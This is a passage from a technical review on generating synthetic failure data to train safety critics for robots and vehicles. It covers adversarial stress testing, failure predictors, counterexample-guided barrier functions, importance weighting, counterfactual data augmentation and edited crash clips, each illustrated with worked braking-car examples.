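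Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on a real robot, using only commands and orientation errors. As in the simulation, the robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3° but not with errors of up to 2°. The robot's orientation estimates had peak errors of almost 3° even on flat indoor ground, so the failure didn't depend on unrealistically large errors.

Shi and colleagues used these fixed limits and a penalty that made the attacks change smoothly, instead of a probability model. They rewarded the adversary for ending the episode quickly, with extra rewards for tilting and shaking the robot and overloading its joints. When they instead rewarded it for lowering the robot's reward, as in RARL, the adversary made the robot walk badly but not fall.

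The search covers only the attacks that the engineer allows. In one experiment, the adversary could push the simple policy sideways in only one direction. After the researchers retrained the policy on these attacks, a new adversary toppled it by pushing from the other side. A critic trained on the first set of falls would have had no examples of the second weakness.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

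Testing a reliable agent produces little data to guide a search for failures, because almost every episode ends safely. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The final agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 300,000 random tests, as many episodes as its training took, would produce fewer than three falls on average, which is too few to train a network to predict them.

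Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often than the final one. Uesato and colleagues used the training records to fit a failure predictor f(x, θ), which estimates the probability that the agent fails from starting state x. The input θ describes the version of the agent, for example by how long it had trained. To attack the final agent, they drew many starting states at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

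The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents per task. In the driving task, the starting condition is the shape of the track, and a failure is a collision with a wall.

| Task | Random testing | With failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method reran the starting states that had caused failures in training. It needed about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid, and it found no failures for one agent, which had learned to handle all of those states.

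The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g measures how difficult a starting state is and h measures how weak the agent is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records contain 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor's estimate of h for the final agent may be badly wrong, but this doesn't affect the search, which uses only the ranking of starting states.

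The assumption fails if the final agent has a weakness that its predecessors didn't share. Suppose early versions of a driving agent crash because they brake too late, and the final version brakes in time but sometimes swerves into a barrier. The predictor would direct the search toward starts with short stopping distances, where the final agent is safe. The failure predictor is a safety critic for starting states, so it would make false-safe errors near barriers.

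More recent work measures how closely the failures of two systems are related. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a cheap *proxy*, such as a simulator or a related policy, to choose tests for an expensive target. They warn that a proxy's failures may be artifacts, so they also train a predictor on the few tests of the target. Around each candidate scenario, they estimate the target's risk as

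average prediction for the target + β × (average proxy result in extra scenarios − average proxy result in the original ones)

The factor β is large when the predictions and the proxy's results rise and fall together and close to zero when they are unrelated. The method then tests scenarios that look risky but differ from those already tested.

Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. How much the proxy helped depended on its correlation with the target. In a test of vision-based vehicle detection, the target used real road images and the proxy used synthetic copies. The correlation was about 0.5, and 24% of the scenes the method chose were failures, compared with 14% when it drew the same number of samples without the proxy. In a motion-planning test, the correlation in the failure regions was only about 0.15, and the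 proxy helped little.

### Searching for errors in the critic

The same kind of search can attack a critic instead of a policy. This is common for learned barrier functions, which must satisfy a condition at every safe state, although training checks only a sample of states. The usual remedy is a loop:

1. Train the barrier function until it satisfies the condition on all sampled states.
2. Freeze it and search the whole region for a state that violates the condition. Such a state is a *counterexample*.
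3. Add the counterexample to the training data and retrain.
4. Stop when a verifier proves that no counterexample remains.

Suppose a critic for the car has learned h = d − v²/16, as if the brakes gave 8 m/s². At 25.2 m from the wall and 20 m/s, h is +0.2, so the critic rates the state as safe. After 0.1 s of full braking at the real 6 m/s², the car is 23.2 m away at 19.4 m/s, and h is −0.3. No action can keep h from turning negative, so the original state is a counterexample. The search found this false-safe error by simulating one step, without waiting for a crash.

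Retraining could also remove this counterexample by raising the score of the next state. But the next search would find another counterexample closer to the wall, and beyond the wall the score has to be negative. With the correct function, h = d − v²/12, full braking keeps the score constant and the search finds no counterexamples.

Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, applied this loop to systems with disturbances of limited size. Their barrier function is a simple polynomial, which keeps the filter fast. In every safe state, some action must satisfy

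h(next state) ≥ h(state) − γ₀ h(state) + L w

The constant γ₀ sets how much of its score the system may lose in one step. The last term is a margin for disturbances, where w is the largest disturbance and L limits how quickly h can change. The verifier divides the region into boxes and tries to prove the condition for each box as a whole. If it can't, it splits the box and tries again until it either proves the condition or returns a counterexample.

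On a laptop, the full loop took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and 12 minutes for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. The safe region for the first system covers about 35% of the states that violate no constraint. Failure may be unavoidable from some of the excluded states, but the loop doesn't check for false-unsafe errors, so others may be safe. For this reason, Shakhesi and colleagues include a training term that favours larger regions. They acknowledge that verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

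*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes three faster searches: following the gradient towards larger violations, training a network to generate counterexamples, and moving a swarm of candidate states through the region. Finding no errors with these methods doesn't prove that there are none.

The loop can also be hard to run. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it usually needs a specially designed starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify. Training can instead use guaranteed bounds for whole regions rather than individual counterexamples. For a simulated quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) goes further and builds the proof into training, so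 that a training error of zero means the barrier is valid.

All these proofs assume a model of the dynamics. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the model from a single recorded trajectory. Its proof requires noise-free data and a list that includes every term in the true equations of motion. If the list left out a term, such as the effect of a wet road, the verifier could certify a boundary that is too close to the wall.

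### Correcting for how often failures happen

A successful search produces far more failures than normal use does. A critic trained on AST's truck episodes to predict the probability of failure would learn that cutting in front of the truck almost always causes a crash, although cutting in never caused one in random testing.

*Importance weighting* corrects for this. If a condition x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the search, each example receives the weight

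w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure probability is then the average of w · c over all episodes, where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of a car's stops happen on ice. From a certain state, the car crashes in 20% of stops on ice and never on a dry road, so its true crash risk is 0.2%. A search simulates 1,000 stops from that state with ice in half of them, and 100 end in a crash.

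| | Stops in the search | Crashes | Weight | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 500 | 100 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 2 |
| Dry road | 500 | 0 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 | 0 |

Weighting the examples lowers the estimated risk from 100/1,000, or 10%, to the correct 2/1,000, or 0.2%. To train a critic, an engineer multiplies each example's error by its weight. Without this correction, a filter that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would intervene here unnecessarily.

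A critic that can detect ice doesn't need this correction, because it learns a risk of 20% on ice and zero on a dry road however many examples of each the search provides. The search inflates the critic's scores only when it controls something the critic can't observe. AST controls disturbances that haven't happened yet, so it inflates the scores of even a critic with perfect sensors. Weights matter less for a reachability critic, which doesn't estimate probabilities.

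The weight of a disturbance sequence is the product of the weights at each step, so it can become extremely small. If a search makes each of 30 disturbances 1.25 times as probable as in real use, the weight is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012. If it makes them 1.5 times as probable, the weight is about 0.000005. One failure of the first kind counts as much as about 240 of the second, so a large collection of failures may contain only a few that affect the estimate.

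Weights also can't make up for failures the search never produces. The formula requires q to be above zero wherever a failure is possible in real use. A search that keeps returning the same kind of crash, as AST did with the truck, can therefore make the estimate too low.

Uesato and colleagues accept a randomly drawn starting state with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A state with a predicted risk of 1% is ten times as likely to enter the test as one with a predicted risk of 0.01%, although its predicted risk is 100 times as high. This choice would give the most precise estimate if the predictor were perfect, and it still lets less risky states enter the test sometimes.

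This method needed 750 episodes in the driving task to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. In the humanoid task, it needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. If the predictor underestimates the risk of some states, the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest also running random tests, and using the estimate from those tests if they produce several failures.

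The correction also depends on knowing p. Warner and colleagues modeled the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow and did not measure the truck's real ones. Reweighted collisions would therefore give the risk for a truck whose sensors barely meet the specification, and a critic trained on them would probably overestimate the risk for a truck with better sensors.

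## Turning recorded safe data into constraint violations

Searching for failures requires a simulator to run the policy in. An engineer with only recordings of safe behaviour can instead edit them to create failures, for example by combining parts of two recordings or moving an obstacle into a machine's recorded path. Much of an edited trajectory is still recorded data, whereas a learned dynamics model has to predict every step of a rollout.

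### Swapping parts of two recordings

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduces a method called CoDA and explains it with billiards. Any ball may hit any other during a game, but at most moments most balls roll on their own. At such a moment, a distant ball's position doesn't affect how a ball moves. CoDA can therefore take one ball's movement from one recording and another ball's movement from a second, and combine them into a new step that is physically possible.

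Consider a scene with a car in state x and a shopping trolley in state y. The driver takes action a, and the next states are x′ and y′. In general, each next state can depend on x, y and a. The car and the trolley are independent within a region of states and actions if, everywhere in that region,

x′ = f(x, a) and y′ = g(y)

In words, the trolley has no effect on the car's next state, and neither the car nor the driver has any effect on the trolley's. Any randomness, such as a gust of wind, must also act on the two separately. CoDA then builds a new step as follows:

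1. It takes two recorded steps in which the car and the trolley were independent.
2. It copies the car's state, action and next state from one step, and the trolley's state and next state from the other.
3. It checks the combination. If the car and the trolley would still be independent, CoDA keeps the new step. Otherwise it discards it.

Suppose that in one recording, the car drives down an empty road at 20 m/s while the trolley stands at the kerb. In another, the car is parked far away while the trolley rolls across the road at 1 m/s. CoDA can combine a step from each of these safe recordings into a new one that starts with the trolley in the middle of the car's lane, 10 m ahead. After 0.1 s, the car is 8 m away and the trolley has moved 10 cm. They haven't touched, so the step is valid. But if the car can brake and not steer, it is now doomed, because it needs 33.3 m to stop and will reach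 the trolley in about half a second, before the trolley can roll out of the way.

CoDA can recombine n recorded steps with m independent parts into up to nᵐ steps, minus those that fail the check. For example, 1,000 recorded steps with a car and a trolley can give up to a million steps before the check.

The physics must also be the same in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which is icy. The floor never changes within either room, so it seems to have no effect on movement. If CoDA then swapped the floors, it would combine a movement from the dry room with the icy floor. Similarly, adding a wet road to a recorded stop at 6 m/s² would produce a stop that is impossible on that road, and a critic trained on it would put the hazard boundary too close to the wall.

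The researchers tested CoDA on a version of Pong, with the two paddles and the ball as the parts. An agent trained on 25,000 recorded steps succeeded 13% of the time. Adding the same number of swapped steps raised this to 44%, while adding rollouts from an ensemble of seven dynamics models raised it to only 19%. Overall, CoDA helped about as much as doubling the real data.

### Combinations that nobody recorded

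CoDA needs parts that are completely separate during a step. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this requirement by training a dynamics model that predicts each part only from the things that influence it. Two parts can then share an influence, such as a robot's hand that is moving both. The model can handle a new combination if the recordings contain enough examples of each part's influences, even if those examples never occurred together.

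In the main test, a simulated robot had to use a hook to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table. The recordings showed it sweeping only one box at a time. An agent trained on these recordings alone succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. Training with MoCoDA's data raised this to 39%, and balancing the data so that all combinations of box positions were about equally common raised it to 84%. With an ordinary dynamics model in place of the divided one, the agent trained on balanced data succeeded in only 26% of attempts.

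MoCoDA uses the divided model only to produce training data, because long-term predictions don't divide in the same way. Whether two billiard balls will collide depends on both, even if they are far apart now. A safety critic also predicts long-term outcomes. The car's next position doesn't depend on the trolley, but the car's risk of a crash does, so the critic has to train on states that include both.

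Both methods require knowing which parts influence each other. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (CAIAC; Armengol Urpí, Bagatella et al., 2024) makes this easier by considering only the robot's influence. CAIAC predicts an object's next state with and without information about the robot's action. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the robot isn't affecting the object, and CAIAC can replace the object with its counterpart from another recording. The method assumes that objects hardly ever affect each other.

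The researchers tested CAIAC in a simulated kitchen, where the recordings always showed the same few sequences of tasks. At test time, they randomly changed the state of other objects, such as a cabinet door. With CAIAC, the robot moved the kettle in 81% of attempts and opened the microwave in 75%. Without swaps, those rates were 7% and 1%. With CoDA, they were 18% and 7%, because its network for detecting influences got them wrong. On the other four tasks, even CAIAC succeeded in at most 14% of attempts.

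### Why swaps stop short of the crash

All three papers train task policies. A safety critic also needs examples of collisions, when parts of a scene influence each other. Swapped steps can move the car 2 m at a time, from 10 m to 2 m from the trolley. In the next step the car hits the trolley, so the two are no longer independent and CoDA discards the step. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts the data towards steps without interactions.

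This gap matters little if any contact counts as a failure. An engineer can compute from the positions that the car has reached the trolley and set the label c to 1. The failure-probability critic's equation doesn't include anything after that point, so the engineer doesn't need to work out how the trolley bounces or the bumper bends.

This matters more when failure depends on what the contact does. In Nakamura and colleagues' block task, the robot arm was allowed to touch the red blocks but not topple them. Swaps could place the arm next to a block in many new positions, but they couldn't show which touches would knock it over. MoCoDA's model can in principle predict such interactions, but only if the recordings contain enough of them.

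A careless check is worse than a strict one because it can let physically impossible steps into the data. In one of CoDA's robot tasks, the researchers treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart. That worked for a robot pushing blocks and pucks, but a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in 0.1 s. If its bumper is 1 m from the trolley, the rule allows the swap, and the new step shows the bumper 1 m beyond the trolley. CAIAC has no final check, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small share of its steps may be impossible.

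If the engineer recomputes the labels from the new positions, the overlap still counts as a collision. But if the labels come from a contact sensor in the original recordings, both labels are 0, and the critic learns that a car can drive through a trolley. This is the same false-safe error as the teleporting car in the UNISafe example.

Distance is also a poor test of independence for people, because they react to what they see. A pedestrian 10 m ahead of a car might jump back, whereas a trolley would keep rolling.

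### Moving the obstacle into the path

Another way to edit a recording is to keep the movement and change what counts as a failure. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method relabels a trajectory with the goal it reached. If a robot pushes a puck to the wrong spot, the recording becomes a successful example of pushing it to that spot. Pitis and colleagues note that this is a special case of their method, because the goal doesn't affect how the puck slides.

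*Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) applies the idea to regions that an agent has to avoid. The method places boxes of random size at random positions and checks whether the recorded trajectory enters any of them. It then copies the trajectory and draws new boxes until the result is the opposite, so the same movements appear once as a violation and once as a success.

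A sequence model called RADT learns from these pairs to choose actions, given a goal, a list of regions and a marker for success or failure. At run time, the marker is always set to success. Trained only on random movements, the model learned to steer a simulated robot arm around a box. With boxes of the largest size used in training, the arm spent 4.9% of its time inside the box under RADT, compared with 1.1% under AM-Lag, the best of the earlier methods in this test. With boxes 25% wider, the figures were 16% for RADT and 26% for AM-Lag, although only AM-Lag had been retrained for the new size.

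The regions in these experiments don't block the arm, so they affect its movement no more than a goal would. A wall would block it, so if an engineer adds one to a recording, the trajectory becomes impossible after the first contact and should end there.

When a wall is added to a recording, the sensor readings also have to change, because the machine's sensors would have detected the wall. *SWAP* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for a humanoid robot that has to duck, twist and sidestep around obstacles. It moves a simulated robot under random commands and computes all the space its body passes through. An obstacle placed outside this space gives a safe example, and one placed inside it gives a collision. *SWAP* then recomputes what the robot's laser scanner would have measured with the obstacle there. This produced 78,900 examples from 2,356 recorded movements.

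The safe examples train a planner that proposes movements. The collisions go into a critic's training data. The critic scores 32 proposals, and the robot carries out the best one. In simulation, the critic raised the average success rate from 72% to 88%. In the three tasks with a wall made of 180 cubes, the share of cubes the robot touched fell from 13% to 2%. A real robot succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts.

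The test walls were new but came from the same family as the training walls. In the examples shown, the closest training wall overlapped with the test wall by 84% to 90%. Yi and colleagues don't claim the method works among arbitrary furniture. They removed recordings in which the robot fell or strayed too far from its commands, so the critic learned about collisions but not falls.

### Violations that braking could have prevented

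As with the truck's crashes in stress testing, a relabelled violation doesn't prove that the collision was unavoidable. Suppose a driver on an empty road brakes gently from 20 m/s, at a steady 4.4 m/s², and stops after 45 m. An engineer edits the recording to add a wall 40 m from where the braking began. The car now reaches the wall after 3 seconds, still moving at 6.7 m/s, so the edited recording contains a crash. But the collision was avoidable when the braking began, because full braking would have stopped the car in 33.3 m, 6.7 m before the wall.

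The crash becomes unavoidable about 1.55 seconds into the recording, when the car has slowed to 13.1 m/s and is 14.3 m from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop with full braking. With steps of 0.1 s, the driver could still have prevented the crash in only the first 16 of the 30 states before it. The recording alone doesn't show when this change happens.

The failure-probability critic learns a score of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, for the first state, which is correct for a driver who keeps braking gently. A reachability critic should instead give that state a value of +6.7 m. If an engineer treated the failure-probability critic's boundary as the hazard boundary, every state between 33.3 and 45 m at 20 m/s would be a false-unsafe error.

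Even as an estimate of the driver's own risk, 0.74 is too high. The driver braked gently because the road was empty, and would probably have braked harder for a wall, so the score is the risk for a driver who can't see the wall. The humanoid's critic also overestimates risk, because it learned from movements that ignored the obstacles. Overestimating risk does less harm when the critic only ranks proposals, because the scores can all be too pessimistic and still be in the right order, but a filter with a fixed threshold would intervene too early.

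Training on single steps instead of whole recordings can partly correct this. The update to the failure-probability critic's score for a recorded step can use the action that the current policy would take next, which may differ from the recorded one. The critic can therefore estimate a new policy's risk from an old policy's recordings, as long as those recordings include the actions that the new policy takes.

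Finding the hazard boundary requires recordings of the best available response. If the engineer adds the same wall to a recording of an emergency stop from 20 m/s, the car stops in time, and the maximum in the reachability equation selects this result over the gentle stop. The boundary then depends on the hardest braking in the data. It is at 45 m if that braking is 4.4 m/s² and at 33.3 m if it is the full 6 m/s². A test driver can record emergency stops on an empty track, and the engineer can add the walls afterwards, so the car never has to approach a real wall.

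Li and Zitnik's experiment with simulated heart cells shows why recordings of a single policy aren't enough. Their model chose genetic changes to turn one type of cell into another, first with no states to avoid. From one starting point, every run passed through an intermediate state A, and from another, every run passed through a state C. When told to avoid these states, the model found a longer route that always bypassed A, but it could only reduce the time it spent in C. Li and Zitnik conclude that C is unavoidable from that starting point. A critic that learned only from the original runs would have treated A and C alike, because both had a visit rate of 100%.

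The choice of obstacles can also distort the critic's scores. Pitis and colleagues warn that choosing goals based on what happened later in a recording can introduce *hindsight bias*. Suppose half of a driver's stops from 20 m/s take 35 m and the other half take 45 m. With a wall at 40 m, the true risk of a collision is 50%. If the engineer adds walls only where the car would hit them, every example with a wall at 40 m comes from a 45 m stop, so the critic learns a risk of 100%.

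Using one violation and one success per recording, as Li and Zitnik do, reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If walls can be up to 100 m away, the violation for the 45 m stop has a wall somewhere in the first 45 m, and the success for the 35 m stop has one somewhere in the last 65 m. The violations are spread over a shorter distance, so they are denser than the successes around 40 m, and the critic learns a risk of about 59% there. Placing walls at random and keeping every result would give the correct 50%.

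### Steering recorded cars into a crash

An engineer can also change the car's path instead of moving the obstacle. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses this kind of edit to train a driving agent. It gives the agent's car a new path while all other road users move as they did in the recording. Real road users would react to the new path, so the method uses the edited steps only to estimate short-term costs.

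In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) use longer edits to correct a world model. They found that driving models trained only on safe recordings have an *optimistic bias*. In such a model's simulations, a pedestrian in the car's path may vanish, or a lawn the car drives onto may turn into asphalt.

To make examples of failure, the researchers start with real driving clips in which people have labelled the objects. They choose a target, such as another car, a building or a point just off the road, and steer the recorded car towards it over 3 seconds. Each new position is a weighted average:

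(1 − w) × position if the car had kept going + w × position on a straight line to the target

The weight w is (k/6)² at step k, with steps of half a second. Halfway through, w is only 0.25, so a car heading for a post 3 m to one side has drifted about 0.4 m. At the end, w is 1 and the car reaches the post. The motion resembles a gradual loss of control, but the formula does not limit acceleration. The sideways acceleration peaks at about 2 m/s² for the post, but it would reach 8 m/s² for a target 12 m to one side, about as much as ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road.

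The researchers then recompute the recorded scene from the car's new position. The scene consists of small cubes, each labelled as empty or as part of an object. The other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, so nobody brakes or swerves, and the car passes through whatever it hits. Yan and colleagues measure a collision's severity by the amount of overlap, although in a real crash the vehicles would stop or deform instead.

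They produced 1,800 clips this way. Of these, 40% show collisions with other road users, 30% show collisions with fixed objects, and 30% show cars leaving the road. During training, 20% of the samples came from these clips and 80% from real driving.

The researchers measured how well each model predicted the occupied space around the car on 450 separate clips with unsafe paths. Their model scored 46, where 100 is a perfect match, compared with 21 and 14 for two models trained only on safe driving. Some of this gain comes from two changes to the model that keep the simulated car on the path it was given. These tests measure how well the model predicts edited crashes, not real ones.

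Yan and colleagues then used the world model to improve DiffusionDrive, an existing driving policy. The policy proposes 64 paths for the same situation, the world model predicts the result of each, and training favours the paths with above-average rewards. The table shows the policy's score on NavSim, a driving benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort.

| World model used to improve the policy | NavSim score |
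|---|---|
| None | 88.1 |
| Trained only on safe driving | 85.3 |
| With edited crashes | 89.1 |
| With edited crashes and changes to the model | 89.3 |
| With edited crashes, changes to the model and more detailed rewards | 89.8 |

The optimistic model made the policy worse, and adding the edited crashes produced most of the improvement. The effect on safety was smaller. The supplement to *AD-R1* reports that the collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.6% and that the share of runs in which the car stayed on the drivable area rose from 96.2% to 97.5%.

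The world model predicts the outcome of a planned path, so its predictions don't show whether a crash is unavoidable. For the car 40 m from the wall, it should predict a crash for the gentle stop and none for the emergency stop. These predictions are enough to teach a policy which path to choose. A safety filter also has to detect when the last safe path is about to disappear, and 64 proposals from one policy may not include that path.

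### How many edited failures to add

Training on too many edited failures can make a policy worse. When Yan and colleagues drew half of the training samples from edited clips instead of a fifth, the world model predicted crashes about equally well, but the policy's NavSim score fell from 89.8 to 87.4, below its score before any improvement. They attribute the drop to the simplified physics in the edited clips, which made the model worse at predicting the rest of the scene. Similarly, Yi and colleagues' humanoid did best with 10% collisions in the data and became too cautious with 50%.

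*OASIS* (2024) works in the opposite direction, generating new data conditioned on low cost. This can help a task policy, which needs good behaviour to learn from. But a safety critic trained only on such data would lack examples of failure, like one trained on the careful driver's recordings.

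## When the critic learns the generator instead of the hazard

A critic can fit every synthetic failure in its training data and still misplace the hazard boundary. The generator may simulate the car's motion incorrectly, mislabel a state, or disturb the car more than any real road could. It may also leave artifacts in the data that are unrelated to danger. These errors need different fixes and don't all bias the critic in the same direction.

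| Error in the synthetic failures | Example with the braking car | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | The simulated brakes are stronger or weaker than the real ones | False-safe if stronger, false-unsafe if weaker |
| Wrong failure labels | The labeller misses crashes, or flags cars that stop just short of the wall | False-safe for missed crashes, false-unsafe for false alarms |
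| Unrealistic adversary | The adversary removes more braking than any real road does | False-unsafe |
| Surface traces | Simulated images are slightly blurred, and every simulated image shows a crash | False-safe for sharp images of danger, false-unsafe for blurred images of safe driving |

### Wrong dynamics

Suppose engineers fit a dynamics model to recordings from a dry test track with good grip, where full braking gives 8 m/s². On ordinary roads the car manages only 6 m/s². At 20 m/s the model puts the boundary at 25 m from the wall instead of 33.3 m, so the critic makes false-safe errors between those distances. A filter that relies on this critic lets the driver coast to 25 m and then brakes fully, and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

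The error is hard to notice in a single step. After 0.1 s of full braking, the model's predicted position is off by 1 cm and its predicted speed by 0.2 m/s. More rollouts don't help, because they all simulate the brakes the same way.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical mechanism that the simulator models incorrectly. Some of these gaps can cancel out. If the model with the strong brakes also includes a 0.4 s delay that the real car doesn't have, it puts the boundary at 33 m for a car at 20 m/s, which is almost exactly right. But it puts the boundary at 68 m instead of 75 m at 30 m/s, and at 10.3 m instead of 8.3 m at 10 m/s. An engineer who checked only 20 m/s could miss both errors.

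A critic can also become too cautious if the world model it learns from lacks an escape maneuver. When Nakamura and colleagues trained their simulated car's world model only on straight driving and left turns, the critic rated states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the obstacle.

The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 m. Suppose the obstacle's centre lies 0.3 m to the left of the car's path. A right turn avoids the obstacle if it starts when the centre is at least 0.69 m ahead, but a left turn has to start at least 1.2 m ahead. A critic that has learned only from left turns makes a false-unsafe error everywhere between these two distances.

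For a reachability critic, optimistic errors are more dangerous than pessimistic ones because the critic scores each state by its best available action. One optimistic prediction can make a state where failure is unavoidable look safe, as with the teleporting car in the UNISafe example. A pessimistic prediction about one action changes the score only if no other action is equally good.

### How far a small model error can move the risk score

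A short derivation bounds how much wrong dynamics can distort the failure-probability critic's scores. Let F(s) be the true score of state s under a fixed policy, and F̂(s) its score under the same policy in the learned model. The model's one-step error ε is the *total-variation distance* between its predictions and reality, which is the largest possible error in the probability it assigns to any event on the next step, in any state.

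For a state that has not failed, F(s) = γ E[F(s′)] and F̂(s) = γ Ê[F̂(s′)], where E averages over the real next states and Ê over the model's. Adding and subtracting γ Ê[F(s′)] gives

F(s) − F̂(s) = γ (E[F(s′)] − Ê[F(s′)]) + γ Ê[F(s′) − F̂(s′)]

The difference E[F(s′)] − Ê[F(s′)] applies the same scores to two distributions. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so its size is at most ε. If Δ is the largest gap between F and F̂ in any state, the last term is at most γΔ. Therefore Δ ≤ γε + γΔ, which gives

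Δ ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.099. Nakamura and colleagues tested this kind of critic with risk thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05, so a model that is wrong on one step in a thousand can introduce an error as large as the whole permitted risk.

This bound is a version of the *simulation lemma*, a standard result about reward critics. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual form overstates the error, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again at every step. Their tighter version, converted to failure scores, is

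Δ ≤ γε / (1 − γ + γε)

For the same numbers, the tighter bound is 0.090. No smaller bound is possible, because the error can be that large. For example, if a car has a one in a thousand chance per step of hitting something that the model leaves out, its true score is 0.090, but the model gives it zero. With γ = 0.999, the simple bound is 0.999, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1, while the tighter bound is 0.50.

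If an engineer picks the fallback policy that looks safest in the model, its real score could be worse than the best policy's by up to twice the bound, or 0.18 here, according to Lobel and Parr's argument.

In practice nobody knows ε, because it has to hold in every state, including those without recordings. Total variation also does not measure how far off a prediction is. If the car's motion contains no randomness, a predicted position that is 1 cm off counts as a completely wrong next state, so ε is 1. The tighter bound is then 0.99, and the derivation is not useful for assessing the model with the strong brakes.

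### Separating wrong dynamics from wrong labels

Measuring the error as a distance avoids this problem. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, do this for agents that learn from imagined rollouts with a learned reward. They bound the gap between a policy's real and imagined total reward by

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))

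Here ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. A reward error counts once at each step, but a dynamics error also changes the states that follow, so its coefficient grows with L_f and L_π.

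In a safety critic, the failure label or margin takes the place of the reward. The two errors differ even more in their effect on a reachability critic. Its score is the worst margin along the best trajectory, so if every margin is off by at most half a metre, so is the score, however long the trajectory. With the strong brakes, by contrast, an error of 1 cm per step grows to 8.3 m.

Timor and colleagues' formula is more useful for telling errors apart than for predicting their size. It held in all 525 simulated configurations they tested, but the typical bound was about 65 times the real gap. The formula also requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, which means roughly that trajectories starting close together must not drift apart. Two cars with slightly different speeds drift further apart at every step, so the braking car doesn't meet this condition. A yes-or-no label doesn't fit the formula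 either, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the wall, which would make L_r infinite.

The two errors also shrink at different rates with more data. In an artificial environment, Timor and colleagues found that the reward error fell in proportion to N^−0.96 and the dynamics error to N^−0.11, where N is the number of training samples. Ten times as much data therefore removed about 89% of the reward error but only 22% of the dynamics error. They note that a reward is a single number, while a next state consists of many, and that the exact rates depend on the networks and the environment. If the pattern also holds for failure labels, most of the error left after a large labelling effort will come from the dynamics.

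Timor and colleagues prove that, for a standard method of training policies, more data can average out random errors in the reward but not systematic ones. The result for random errors doesn't carry over to yes-or-no failure labels, because their errors never average to zero. A safe state has the label 0, so a mistake can only raise it.

Suppose a labeller flags one safe image in a thousand as a crash, at random. For a car that never crashes, the failure-probability critic then learns a score q that satisfies

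q = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.99 × q

The solution is 0.091, a false alarm nearly the same size as one that a dynamics error of 0.001 can cause. Missed crashes lower the score instead. The best vision-language model in Tabbara and colleagues' test detected 56.4% of failures. If a crash is visible in only one image, labels of this quality would reduce the doomed car's score at 30 m from 0.79 to 0.45.

Labels can be wrong even if the classifier makes no mistakes on real images. In the Latent Safety Filter, the failure classifier learns from encodings of real images, but during the critic's training it scores latent states predicted by the transition model. If these states differ slightly from the encodings, the classifier may mislabel them.

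### Why synthetic data can ruin a reward critic

Both kinds of error have caused complete failures in practice. The best-studied case is MBPO, the algorithm Janner and colleagues used to introduce branched rollouts. It adds imagined steps to SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC, using single-step rollouts that made up 95% of MBPO's training data.

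MBPO's synthetic rollouts helped on six tasks from the OpenAI Gym benchmark collection. On six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and includes similar robots, MBPO never did better than a random policy, although SAC learned those tasks. In one of the failed tasks, where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share of synthetic data severely hurt performance.

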